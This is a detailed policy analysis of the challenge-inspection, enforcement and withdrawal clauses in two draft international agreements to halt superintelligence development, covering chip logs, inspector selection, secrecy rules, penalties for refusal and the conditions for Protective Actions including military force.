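Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine records of large training runs and the chips' activity logs, which could show whether the chips had executed only licensed code. However, they think inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the agreement required chips to keep such logs. Chips in a secret warehouse might have no logs, or the host might have altered the logs.

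Logs are also of little use to inspectors who cannot read their format. According to Scher and colleagues, the 1991 START I treaty dealt with a similar problem in missile tests by requiring each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted in flight, along with any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. An agreement that lets inspectors see logs would similarly need to require the inspected party to explain how to read them.

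Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding method called compute accounting, which works as follows:

1. The operator keeps a registry of everything its chips have done.
2. Verifiers rerun some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. They add up the chip-hours that the confirmed jobs explain.
4. If too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out.

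The table applies this to the warehouse, again with the chips at 40% of full speed. It shows the share of all chip-hours the host would have to explain before inspectors could rule out a single violation.

| Period since the chips were installed | To exclude a new run of 10^24 FLOP | To exclude further training of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 76% | 97.6% |
| 90 days | 92% | 99.2% |
| 1 year | 98% | 99.8% |

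Even an honest operator would struggle to document 99.8% of a year's activity, including the hours when chips were idle or broken. The method suits declared data centres, where the registry starts on the first day. The host of a secret warehouse would have to reconstruct its records afterwards, and inspectors would have little reason to trust them.

Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside the chips, by measuring power use or traffic between servers. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could disguise training if it accepted a modest loss of speed. The measurements are more reliable if an inspector first takes them while reading the code the chips are running, then uses that record as a baseline. This can help to monitor a site after the inspection, but it cannot show what the chips were doing in the month before.

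The visit may therefore not establish whether a forbidden model existed. The Council could still find a violation, since the undeclared chips are enough. But removing the servers would not remove any copies of the model stored elsewhere.

### Whether anyone is doing banned research

Both drafts restrict research as well as hardware. The coalition draft's restrictions include work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A building could house a banned research project without containing any AI chips, so counting chips would not reveal it.

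Code is the most direct evidence. For supervised training runs, the coalition draft provides a whitelist of permitted techniques, and Scher and colleagues would treat the discovery of an unlisted technique as evidence of restricted research. Inspectors could make the same comparison at a suspected site if the host let them read the code. They would also need to know where the code came from, because a developer might have copied an old technique that was missing from the list.

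Interviews are the other main method. Wasil and colleagues suggest semi-structured interviews with key staff, and nuclear inspectors are already allowed to interview operators when looking for undeclared material under the Additional Protocol. An engineer could explain in minutes what would take days to work out from files, but may say very little if a government official is listening. The coalition draft allows officials to monitor its regular interviews of researchers, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. Article X has no rule on whether officials may listen.

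Inspectors may find it easier to track people than buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. If twenty of those people worked at a supposed logistics firm, inspectors would have good reason to ask what they did there. A staff list would therefore be valuable to inspectors, but neither draft entitles them to one.

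Even with full access, inspectors might disagree about what they had found. The coalition draft permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. But a single project can serve such an application and advance general capabilities too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this overlap with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, instead of establishing whether a substance is present as chemical inspectors do.

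### How approving inspectors could become a second veto

In both drafts, the state requesting the inspection and the inspected state must each approve the team. This prevents the inspected state from choosing lenient inspectors and lets it keep out people it suspects of spying.

Neither draft limits how many proposed inspectors a state may reject or requires it to give reasons. A state could reject every candidate, and no team would then have the right to enter. Under the ISIA draft, the inspected state could therefore stop an inspection alone, even if eight members of the Council had voted for it. Under the coalition draft, the United States and China can already block an inspection in the Council, but the only veto other countries have is their power to reject inspectors.

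The drafts provide no default inspection team if the requesting state and the host can't agree on one. The requesting state could reasonably argue that the host must still accept somebody within 24 hours, because it has to grant access by then.

Both drafts direct the international body to work with the parties to "maintain lists of approved inspectors for this purpose". These standing lists could remove the host's veto at the time of an inspection if every party has already approved everyone on them, but the veto remains if the lists only name candidates for the two states to consider.

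Even lists approved in advance would need a limit on rejections, or a state could reject almost everyone. Suppose the agency proposes 200 inspectors and lets each state strike off up to a quarter of them once a year, with no changes after an inspection is called. Any two states could together remove at most 100 names, so at least 100 would remain acceptable to both. If each could strike off half, they might remove opposite halves and leave nobody. The limit should also apply separately to each speciality. Otherwise, a host could reject all the machine learning experts and accept only inspectors who can count servers.

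This would be easier to arrange under the ISIA draft, whose inspectors are international officials. Under the coalition draft, many candidates would probably be American or Chinese officials. If half the list were American and China could exclude only a quarter of the names, it could not exclude all the Americans, and it would probably refuse to join on those terms.

### Recruiting people who can do the work

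According to figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, pay for senior machine learning engineers starts at $500,000 a year, about four times what the best-paid nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn.

The gap affects some inspection tasks more than others. Recognising a new training method in unfamiliar code takes someone who could work at a leading developer. A data centre technician can identify and count chips, and the agency could hire technicians for much less.

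A small inspectorate could afford to match industry pay. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many specialists $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, roughly the price of 1,600 H100s. Such salaries might still be difficult to offer, because the specialists would earn several times as much as other international civil servants, perhaps including the head of the agency.

Keeping inspectors would also be hard. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. They estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an inspector who stayed for seven years would have to keep up with three to fourteen such changes.

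The comparison with industry pay depends on the industry carrying on as before. Under either MIRI-linked draft, most frontier development would stop, and Scher and colleagues recognise that technical experts might lose their jobs. The agency could hire some of them. The International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, is a precedent. If an agreement let frontier development continue, the agency would not have this supply of candidates.

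Former developers would be good at spotting a disguised project. They would also be best able to understand and reuse a host's secrets, which gives the host a reason to reject them as inspectors.

### What inspectors may report

Inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and pass on to the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the agreement. The inspectors themselves apparently decide what is pertinent. In the warehouse, the number and type of chips would clearly qualify, but the names of a cloud company's customers normally would not. Those names might become pertinent if a customer had rented the chips for a forbidden training run.

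Since the drafts cover research as well as chips, much of a technology company's confidential work could count as pertinent. But inspectors who came across an unrelated crime would apparently have to keep it from the Council. The clause mentions only the Council, so a requesting state without a seat has no stated right to learn what the inspectors found.

Neither draft sets a penalty for an inspector who leaks. Both make it a violation to expose a whistleblower's identity, but neither has an equivalent rule for a host's secrets. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues. A government about to open a secret building to inspectors would probably want at least that much protection.

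The rule offers even less protection under the coalition draft. The duty of absolute care forbids inspectors from sharing the host's secrets with colleagues at home, but the parties may use their intelligence services for inspections, and the clause provides no way to check that inspectors comply. The Coalition Technical Body must also give the US and Chinese governments the results unfiltered, so it could not remove a secret that an inspector included by mistake.

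Article IV prohibits inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the facility during supervised training runs. The same rule at suspected sites would stop them from leaving with a copy of a model. But they would then have to finish their analysis inside the building, so the lack of a rule on how long they may stay would matter more.

### Suspected military sites

Article VII of the coalition draft allows the technical body to vary its monitoring methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how important it is to national security. Sensitive facilities might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues have in mind military and intelligence data centres that exceed the sixteen-H100 threshold but do no AI work. They admit that other states may see the arrangement as unfair.

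Article VII is unclear on whether a host could claim the same treatment in a challenge inspection. It begins with "declared" clusters, but its paragraph on sensitive facilities refers only to "different" clusters, so a host could argue that a suspected military data centre qualifies.

The better reading is that it does not. At a declared facility, automated monitoring can make up for what inspectors aren't allowed to see. An undeclared site has no such equipment, so inspectors would have no substitute for the physical access they were denied. Restricting access there would also reward a state for not declaring the site. Still, the point is too important to leave to interpretation, because a state with something to hide could hide it on a military base.

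Monitoring a site from outside would be the least intrusive option. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a missile plant and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. Similar monitoring around a data centre could measure power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think that this would provide some clues, but that reasonable assurance would probably also require inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips.

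Random sampling could give inspectors more evidence while leaving most of the equipment closed. Suppose a military building contains 500 servers, which the host says are for payroll and logistics. The inspectors pick some at random, and the host opens only those. The table shows the chance that the sample includes at least one AI server.

| AI servers among the 500 | Chips in them | Chance of finding one in a sample of 20 | Chance of finding one in a sample of 100 |
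|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| 10 | 80 | 34% | 90% |
| 3 | 24 | 12% | 49% |

A fairly small sample would probably reveal a large cluster. But to have a 95% chance of finding the smallest cluster that the drafts cover, inspectors would have to open about 315 of the 500 servers. These figures hold only if inspectors can see all 500 and the host cannot influence which ones they pick.

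States could avoid some of these disputes by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible, as *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends. That would help with declared data centres, but a military that wanted AI for its own operations would have good reasons to keep its chips near them.

### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors could settle the matter, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests out. An article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on defence and strategy, uses this episode as a warning for AI agreements. (The MIRI-linked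 drafts would allow 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, nearly three times what Washington wanted in 1963.)

The article considers a US–Chinese agreement under which each side must declare large training runs. Its central argument is that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse:

1. To show that it is complying, a state has to give access that also reveals things a rival could use.
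2. If it shields those things, the rival is left with doubts.
3. Better AI tools help the rival detect violations, but they also help it draw unrelated conclusions from the same data, so the state has more reason to shield.
4. The rival's domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubts and demand more access.

A monitor who only wants to check whether a training run stayed below the compute limit might ask how many chips a facility has, how they are connected and used, and what network traffic they produce. The answers could also reveal how quickly the host country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do secret work. The host also has to consider what a rival could infer years later by applying better AI to data it has kept.

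A War on the Rocks article draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. The article places AI data centres between the two because they are large industrial installations, but the same chips may do commercial, intelligence and military work.

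The article proposes a design requirement called "filterability". This means that monitoring should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Whether this is possible against a determined government "remains conjecture", according to the article.

Researchers who study privacy-preserving verification are more hopeful. In principle, a data centre that both sides trust could rerun a host's declared job and report only whether the declaration was true, without revealing the code or the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes combining such a centre with simple verification devices inside ordinary data centres. It concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort.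 This estimate assumes that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.

Scher and Thiergart see practical obstacles to the trusted centre. It would receive code that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons, and both sides would have to believe that the code could not leak. The centre might also need new hardware. They also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that one version of this device would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. They suggest that physical access can often substitute for such tools until they exist, though it would expose more secrets.

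These replies are strongest for declared data centres, where the parties can install the devices in advance. A secret warehouse would have no such devices. The host could send its records to the trusted centre after an inspection, and the centre could confirm that the declared jobs took place, but not that the host had declared everything.

A challenge inspection also avoids part of the problem because it produces only a single snapshot. Much of the concern in War on the Rocks is about long series of data, which could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. If inspectors report only that a building contains no AI chips, a rival can learn little else from that report, however good its tools become.

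How much a host must reveal depends on what the inspectors are checking. They can count chips without learning what the chips do. To rule out a prohibited training run, they need logs and perhaps code. To check for banned research, they may have to read the methods a laboratory most wants to protect, and no filter can fully separate the evidence they need from those secrets.

An agreement could grant access in steps. Inspectors would first look for AI chips and ask for logs only if they found an undeclared cluster. They would read code only if the logs were missing or did not show what the cluster was used for. A bank with an ordinary data centre would have to show them little more than its hardware. Suspected research would need a separate procedure, since there may be no chips to find, and the agreement could require stronger evidence before inspectors used it.

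## What follows refusal, obstruction or a proven violation

A host state can refuse a challenge inspection, or admit the inspectors and then obstruct their work. If it does neither, the inspectors may find undeclared chips or a forbidden project. Both MIRI-linked drafts cover all three cases with one clause in Article XI, which lists measures the Executive Council can take after it determines that a state has violated the agreement.

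### Refusing entry

Article X of the ISIA draft requires the host to grant access within 24 hours but attaches no penalty to a refusal. The coalition draft has the same gap. Both drafts do say that mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing a protected identity, "constitutes a violation" that the Council can deal with under Article XI. A state that refused entry could therefore argue that refusal is not a violation, since neither draft calls it one. The argument is weak, because breaking a binding duty is a violation even if the text doesn't say so. But it would give the state's allies on the Council a reason to vote against a finding. Adding a sentence that says refusal is a violation would remove that reason.

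Elsewhere, the drafts attach consequences to a lack of access without requiring proof of a violation. If international staff cannot see enough of the training data, they can deny permission for a supervised training run. If monitors cannot establish that a declared cluster is used only for permitted work, the operator must power it off.

The same approach could require the host to cut power to a suspected building until inspectors entered. Other states could use thermal satellites to check whether the building cooled down. A building that stored a hospital's records would need an exception, but a dishonest host would claim that exception too.

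### Obstructing the inspectors

Obstruction is harder to define than refusal, because a host may have good reasons to conceal some things from inspectors. For example, a host that opens three of its 500 servers and calls the rest classified might be protecting a payroll system or hiding a cluster. The AI drafts have no list of permitted protections like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they don't distinguish lawful protection from obstruction.

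The drafts prohibit "deliberate concealment measures" only when they impede national technical means, such as satellites, so the rule does not cover hiding something from an inspector inside a building. Article V forbids states from concealing chips to avoid declaring them, but the Council could hardly apply it until someone had found the chips.

A guilty host would do better to obstruct than to refuse, because it could claim to have cooperated and the inspectors might leave with nothing definite to report. An agreement could counter this by having inspectors record each request the host turned down and the reason it gave. The agreement could also list acts that count as refusal, such as keeping a room locked throughout the visit, wiping logs after an inspection is requested, or rejecting every proposed inspector.

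A dispute over obstruction can last for years, as it did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq's failure to comply with the commission's inspections eventually led to Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 bombing campaign that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their enforcement clause. A delay like the seven years between the war and the bombing would be too long to stop a prohibited training run, which a hidden cluster of a thousand H100s could finish in about a month.

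### What the Council can do about a violation

Once the Council finds a violation, whether a refusal or a hidden data centre, it can use four listed measures. Two depend on the violator's cooperation, and the other two depend on other states.

| Measure in Article XI | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require more monitoring or restrictions | The violator | A state that turned away inspectors may turn away monitors too |
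| Require the surrender of AI hardware | The violator | The Council has to know what hardware exists, and Article XI names no recipient |
| Call for sanctions | Other parties | No party has a duty to impose them |
| Recommend Protective Actions | Other parties | The conditions in Article XII still apply |

The list is open-ended, so the Council could adopt other measures. But neither draft ties the response to the seriousness of the violation. A university that forgot to register 24 H100s and a government that hid 100,000 would face the same possible measures. The Council could therefore be lenient towards honest mistakes, but it could also punish rivals more severely than friends.

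Scher and colleagues base these remedies partly on Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which reserves its strongest measures for cases that may seriously damage the convention's purpose. The convention also provides for referring cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Scher and colleagues expect their proposed Council's recommendations to reach the UN in a similar way, but Article XI of their draft does not require referral.

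States deciding whether to impose sanctions would want to see the evidence. When a declared training run breaks the rules, the ISIA draft requires the agency to give every party enough information to judge for itself. The draft has no such requirement for the results of a challenge inspection, although the Conference of the Parties considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it.

Both drafts also require each government to penalise researchers and organisations that do restricted research, severely enough to deter them. Such penalties could deter a rogue company, but a government will not prosecute engineers for a secret project that it ordered. Notes to both drafts raise the possibility of extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately seek to build superintelligence. An international court might then be able to try people whom their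 own government had protected, if that government ever handed them over.

### How the two drafts differ

Articles XI and XII of the coalition draft closely follow the ISIA draft. Apart from spelling, capitalisation and the choice between "treaty" and "agreement", these are the differences:

| Point | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of most duties | "Shall" | Present tense, such as "Parties minimize collateral harm" |
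| Who compiles further documents in a dispute | The Technical Secretariat | The CTB |
| What force must be necessary and proportionate to prevent | "Activities" | "Such activities" |
| Who verifies that a threat has ended | "AIAI", which the draft does not define | The coalition |
| Who certifies that the activities have stopped | The ISIA | The coalition |
| Whom an attacking state tells when it considers the threat over | The ISIA | The CTB |
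| Who receives the Council's review of an attack | The Conference of the Parties | Not stated |

Treaties normally use "shall" for a binding duty. The coalition draft uses the present tense instead, so a state might argue that it only describes what parties expect to do. MIRI's summary calls several of these provisions obligations, which suggests the drafters meant them to bind, and restoring "shall" would make that explicit.

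The remedies in the two drafts differ much more because of the voting rules than because of the wording. Under the coalition draft, either founder can block a finding that it committed a violation, which also blocks every measure in Article XI. It can also block a finding that its own attack on another country was unjustified. Under the ISIA draft, a majority of the Council could make either finding, and the Conference would hear the result of any review of an attack.

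### When a state may use Protective Actions

Protective Actions include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chip clusters, and destroying hardware by military force. The Council can recommend them, but Article XII also lets any state party that meets the conditions act on its own judgment, without the Council's permission and without first following the steps in Article XI. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

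Before acting, the state needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence, or intends to do so imminently. Those activities must also violate one of six listed articles, which cover the basic ban, training, chip consolidation, chip production, chip use and restricted research. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Except in urgent cases, the state must first try other approaches, such as trade or asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

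The condition about aims is easier to meet for some violations than for others. The ISIA draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, but it has no such presumption for undeclared chips. A state that found 4,000 unregistered H100s in a warehouse would have proof of a violation of Article V, but it would still need evidence of what their owner intended to use them for.

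Proportionality should also limit attacks over small violations. Because the training limit is below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect danger, bombing a data centre to prevent one run slightly over the limit would be hard to justify. An attacker would need evidence of a more serious violation, such as a series of runs or a banned method that made each run more effective.

The ISIA draft does not include a challenge inspection among the approaches that a state must try before using force. Adding one would have little downside. The draft already commits the parties to dispute resolution "to minimize unnecessary Protective Actions", and an inspection could show that there was nothing to attack. The exception for emergencies would still apply when a government believed it could not wait.

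During an attack, parties must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical". They may not use the attack to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. The attacking state must also publish a statement that:

1. explains the protective purpose of the action;
2. identifies the AI activities and assets it targets;
3. sets the conditions for ending it;
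4. commits the state to stop once those conditions are met.

The state has to publish this statement at the start or "as soon as security permits". Article XII sets no final deadline, so a government that sabotaged a training run through a cyberattack could keep the operation secret for years. The statement does not have to include the evidence, so other countries might learn what a state had bombed without being able to judge whether it had good reason to attack.

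A Protective Action must end when the international body certifies that the activities have stopped, when the surrender or destruction of the chips or other assets is verified, or when the attacking state decides that the threat has abated. Certification would normally require people on site, so a state that had refused an inspection could help to end an attack by letting inspectors in. Protective Actions are therefore partly a way to force states to admit inspectors.

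Under the coalition draft, certification comes from "the coalition", but the draft does not name the organ that would issue it. If the Executive Council issued it, an attacking founder could withhold its agreement and continue the attack. The ISIA draft is also unclear about who inside the agency would decide, but no single member of its Council could block a vote.

The other parties, including the target if it is one, promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative or respond to them with reprisals or sanctions. But the promise covers only actions that meet the requirements of Article XII, and a government whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably insist that the action did not. The Council has no deadline for its review, so the target would have to decide how to respond before the Council had ruled.

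### Whether a refusal is evidence

Suppose the Council calls for an inspection of a disused factory and the host refuses. The drafts do not settle whether the refusal is itself credible evidence of prohibited development or only a breach of the duty to give access. The answer could determine whether the agreement permits another state to bomb the factory.

The case for treating the refusal as evidence is that an innocent state has good reason to accept an inspection. It could quickly end a dangerous suspicion, and each draft requires inspectors to protect the state's secrets. A state that still refuses probably has something to hide. The Council will also have already judged that credible information pointed to the site, so the refusal adds to an existing case. And if a refusal could never count as evidence, a state with a secret project would have a strong reason to refuse.

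The danger is that states would use force on suspicion. Governments have secrets that have nothing to do with AI, and a military might refuse to open a building that held only a signals intelligence unit. Suppose again that a suspected building has a 30% chance of holding a forbidden cluster and a guilty host would refuse 95% of the time. The table shows how many of the buildings whose hosts refused would be harmless.

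| How often innocent hosts refuse | Share of refused buildings that are harmless |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% | 5% |

If states attacked after every refusal, even the middle row would mean that one attack in five hit a harmless building.

The text better supports the view that a refusal breaches only a procedural duty. The challenge inspection right is in Article X, which is not among the six articles whose violation can justify Protective Actions. A refusal is also not direct evidence of what is in the building. On this reading, the Council could find a violation and demand more monitoring or call for sanctions, but it could not properly recommend force without evidence that one of the six articles had been breached.

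Under this reading, a state may face almost no penalty for refusing. The host has already kept out one group of foreigners, so it can ignore a demand to admit another. Sanctions depend on other governments, some of which will be its allies. A state that valued its secret project highly enough would accept the penalty and continue.

The two readings can be partly reconciled. A government can give a refusal some weight without treating it as sufficient grounds for action, as it would with any other ambiguous fact. It could consider the refusal alongside satellite images, chip records and a whistleblower's account, and decide whether together they justified action. But Article XII does not require the government to reason this way or to explain to anyone else how it reached its conclusion.

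A fixed penalty for refusal, short of force, would help more than a better definition of evidence. Innocent states would have a stronger reason to admit inspectors, so they would refuse less often, and each remaining refusal would be a better sign of guilt. In the table, cutting innocent refusals from 10% to 2% reduces the share of harmless buildings among those where inspectors are refused from 20% to 5%. Some guilty states would respond by admitting inspectors and then obstructing them, so the penalty would have to cover obstruction too.

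### Penalties short of force

The obvious penalty for a state that refuses an inspection is to restrict its access to chips. Under the ISIA draft, the agency by default approves sales of AI chips between parties and denies sales to outsiders. A refusing state could lose this default approval until it admitted inspectors. The draft comes close to this for chip-making equipment, because the agency must assess the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The agency could reasonably treat a refusal as a sign of both risks.

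Scher and Thiergart describe a similar tool, a shared list of countries to which members restrict exports of AI chips and major components. In effect, sellers would need a licence from an international authority. They warn that such an arrangement seems hard to maintain if a country later decides to break it. A supplier with close ties to the refusing state could start selling again, and the state would turn to that supplier first.

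Export controls would slow the expansion of a secret data centre but would not stop the training run inside it, because they have no effect on chips that a state already has. Hardware controls could act faster. Scher and colleagues suggest locks that would let new AI chips keep working only while several countries renew their approval. They also mention kill switches through which the United States and China could permanently shut off each other's clusters. They propose both measures to discourage withdrawal, but their draft includes neither.

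The same locks could disable a refusing state's declared clusters until it gave access. This would be a serious penalty for a country whose companies depended on those clusters, and it would be reversible, unlike a kill switch or an airstrike. Its main weakness is that older chips in a hidden building would have no locks. A founder might also fear that its rival would refuse approval for some unrelated reason.

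Few other proposals go this far. Forethought would bar countries that are not in good standing from AI-related trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* would let safety institutes order a pause, but this works only if the developer or its government obeys.

### Objections to the use of force

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. An attack on a Chinese, Russian or American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, and the target might not accept the attacker's assurance that the aim was limited. The precedents in the coalition draft's notes do little to address this risk, because neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to respond with. Those precedents include the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

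MIRI's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* accepts that enforcement could lead to war if a violator chose to escalate, and argues that saving humanity would justify it. It says states should make their readiness to use force very clear, so that nobody miscalculates and force is never needed. It expects few violations. Leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, themselves included, would have no reason to build it. A leader who disagreed would still hesitate to defy an alliance including the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

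This is persuasive for a small country facing that whole alliance, but less so when the violator is one of the alliance's leading members, because the others would then have to threaten a nuclear power without its help. The argument also depends on how certain leaders are of the danger. MIRI concedes that a state might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of gaining great power and a 5% chance of extinction. Such a state would probably also refuse inspectors and regard an attack on its data centre as ordinary aggression.

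The legal objection begins with the UN Charter, which requires member states to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force" (quoted in Carayannis and Draper, 2022, *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*). The ban covers threats, so even the clear warnings that MIRI recommends could raise a legal problem. The drafts rely on Article 51, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The drafts respond that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defence. Agreement on this among the treaty's parties would not settle the matter, because the Charter prevails over other treaties when obligations conflict.

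Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, under which the Security Council may order military measures. That is a much firmer legal basis, but any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, whereas Article XII would let one state act alone. If the other permanent members agreed, the United States and China could avoid much of the difficulty by asking the Security Council to endorse the agreement in advance and to authorise specific enforcement measures.

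In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, one commenter objected that a treaty authorising strikes would be unprecedented and set a bad example. The commenter supported Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, but pointed out that governments never signed an agreement to bomb suspected reactors. States sometimes used force against nuclear programmes without promising it beforehand, and nuclear weapons still spread less than many experts had feared.

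Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They chose to be explicit because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and believe it works better when everyone knows what to expect. Written rules can also limit when and how states use force. According to MIRI, governments that recognised the danger might attack anyway, so the agreement tries to give them verification and dispute resolution as alternatives. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher presents past treaties as evidence that states have done similar things to some extent, not as proof that the proposal is normal.

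The value of written limits depends on whether they prevent states from using enforcement as a pretext for other aims. Article XII prohibits familiar aims such as seizing territory or overthrowing a government, but it does not list economic advantage. Destroying a rival's largest data centres would set back the rival's companies for years, even if the attacker took nothing and left the next day. Requiring the attacker to disclose its evidence would make such a pretext harder to maintain, but the required statement covers only purposes, targets and conditions.

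If the Council decides that an attack was not necessary, proportionate or properly targeted, it can apply the measures in Article XI. These fit the situation badly because they were written for states that misuse AI. For example, more monitoring of the attacker's data centres would not help the country it bombed. The Council could call for sanctions or even recommend Protective Actions against the attacker, but the conditions for Protective Actions would be hard to meet unless the attacker was also developing superintelligence.

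### Abusive requests

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the AI drafts contain no penalty for a state that requests inspections to harass a rival or look for secrets. The host could complain under Article XI but would struggle to show a violation, since neither draft forbids a baseless request.

An AI agreement should not charge the requesting state for every inspection that finds nothing. If one request in five uncovered a violation, states would pay for four inspections for each violation they exposed, which would discourage justified requests too. It would be fairer to penalise a state only if it knew its information was false or left out facts that would have explained away the suspicion. The Council could recover costs in those cases and suspend the state's right to make requests if it did this repeatedly. Neither penalty would apply when the Council had acted on staff analysis,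 because no state would have made a request.

### Clearing a state and paying for disruption

Neither draft requires the Council to announce that an inspection found no violation, to close the case, or to tell the state that raised the concern. A compliant state that admits inspectors therefore has no right to an official finding in its favour. Under Article XII, a state can obtain certification that dangerous activities have ceased, but only as a way to end Protective Actions already taken against it.

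A useful clearance would be narrow. It might certify that inspectors entered every room of a building on a certain date and found no covered chip cluster. How much this should reassure other states depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a cluster if there was one. If those states had put the chance of a hidden cluster at 30%, and inspectors had a 90% chance of finding it, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 4%. If the host could have removed the chips during the wait, and inspectors had only a 50% chance of finding them, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

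The clearance should also limit further action. At present, the Council could send inspectors back to the same building on the same information, and a party could still use that information to justify an attack. An agreement could require new evidence for either step. This would give innocent states a much stronger reason to admit inspectors, although states with secret intelligence might resist any limit on how they can act.

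Under either draft, a host gets no compensation for disruption. At the ISIA draft's price, 10,000 H100s cost about $312 million. If their owner expects to use them for four years, each idle day wastes about $214,000 of hardware. Lost business could cost more. The regular budget could cover such claims when an inspection finds no violation. All parties fund that budget under the ISIA draft, and the members of the Executive Council fund it under the coalition draft. Neither draft requires anyone to compensate a country whose data centre another state wrongly destroyed, though that claim would be far larger.

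### Leaving the agreement to avoid inspection

A state that does not want inspectors can also withdraw. Both drafts allow this if the state decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The state remains a party during that year, so it must still accept an inspection that the Council has called.

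Under the ISIA draft, the withdrawing state must also cooperate in certifying that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer its covered chip clusters and equipment such as chip-making machines to agency-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for these requirements. They want any departing state to give up its AI infrastructure so that others have less reason to attack it.

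The coalition draft has nearly the same rules, except that the Executive Council approves who takes control of the hardware. The draft does not specify whether a withdrawing founder keeps its seat on the council during the notice period. If the founder does keep it, the United States or China could withdraw and reject every proposed custodian for its own chips. The withdrawing country would still have to disable the chips, but only the other founder could realistically press it to do so.

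The rules are least effective against a state that has already cheated. It could surrender every declared cluster and keep a secret one. With a thousand H100s, the secret cluster could finish about a dozen prohibited training runs during the year's notice of withdrawal. Challenge inspections would be especially valuable in that year because the agency would soon lose its right of entry. But the usual limit of 20 would still apply unless the Council raised it, and a withdrawing state would have less reason than ever to honour a request.

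Scher and colleagues accept that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea from continuing its nuclear weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their draft agreement, a state that withdraws remains subject to Protective Actions. Besides kill switches and chip locks, they suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. A state would have to accept that arrangement before any dispute arose, and one that was already planning to leave would probably refuse.

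## Sites and activities that the clauses do not reach

When a state's withdrawal takes effect, inspectors lose their right to enter, and the state has the same status as countries that never signed. Article X of each AI draft lets the Executive Council ask these non-parties for information. It places the duty to admit inspectors on "the nation in which the site is present". Despite its broad wording, this phrase covers only parties, because a treaty can't bind a state that hasn't joined it, and the article is written as if the inspected state is a party.

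### Countries that never join

Take a country that bought 10,000 H100s before the agreement began and then refused to sign. Three tools remain.

Both drafts presume that members will refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that have not joined. A company in one of these countries could still rent chips in a member state over the internet, but monitors there would check what it ran. The ISIA draft's commentary on Article VI suggests that members could ban such rentals too. Both drafts also encourage members to look for dangerous AI activity in non-party countries, but do not require it. Members could also use force, since Protective Actions can target non-parties as well as parties.

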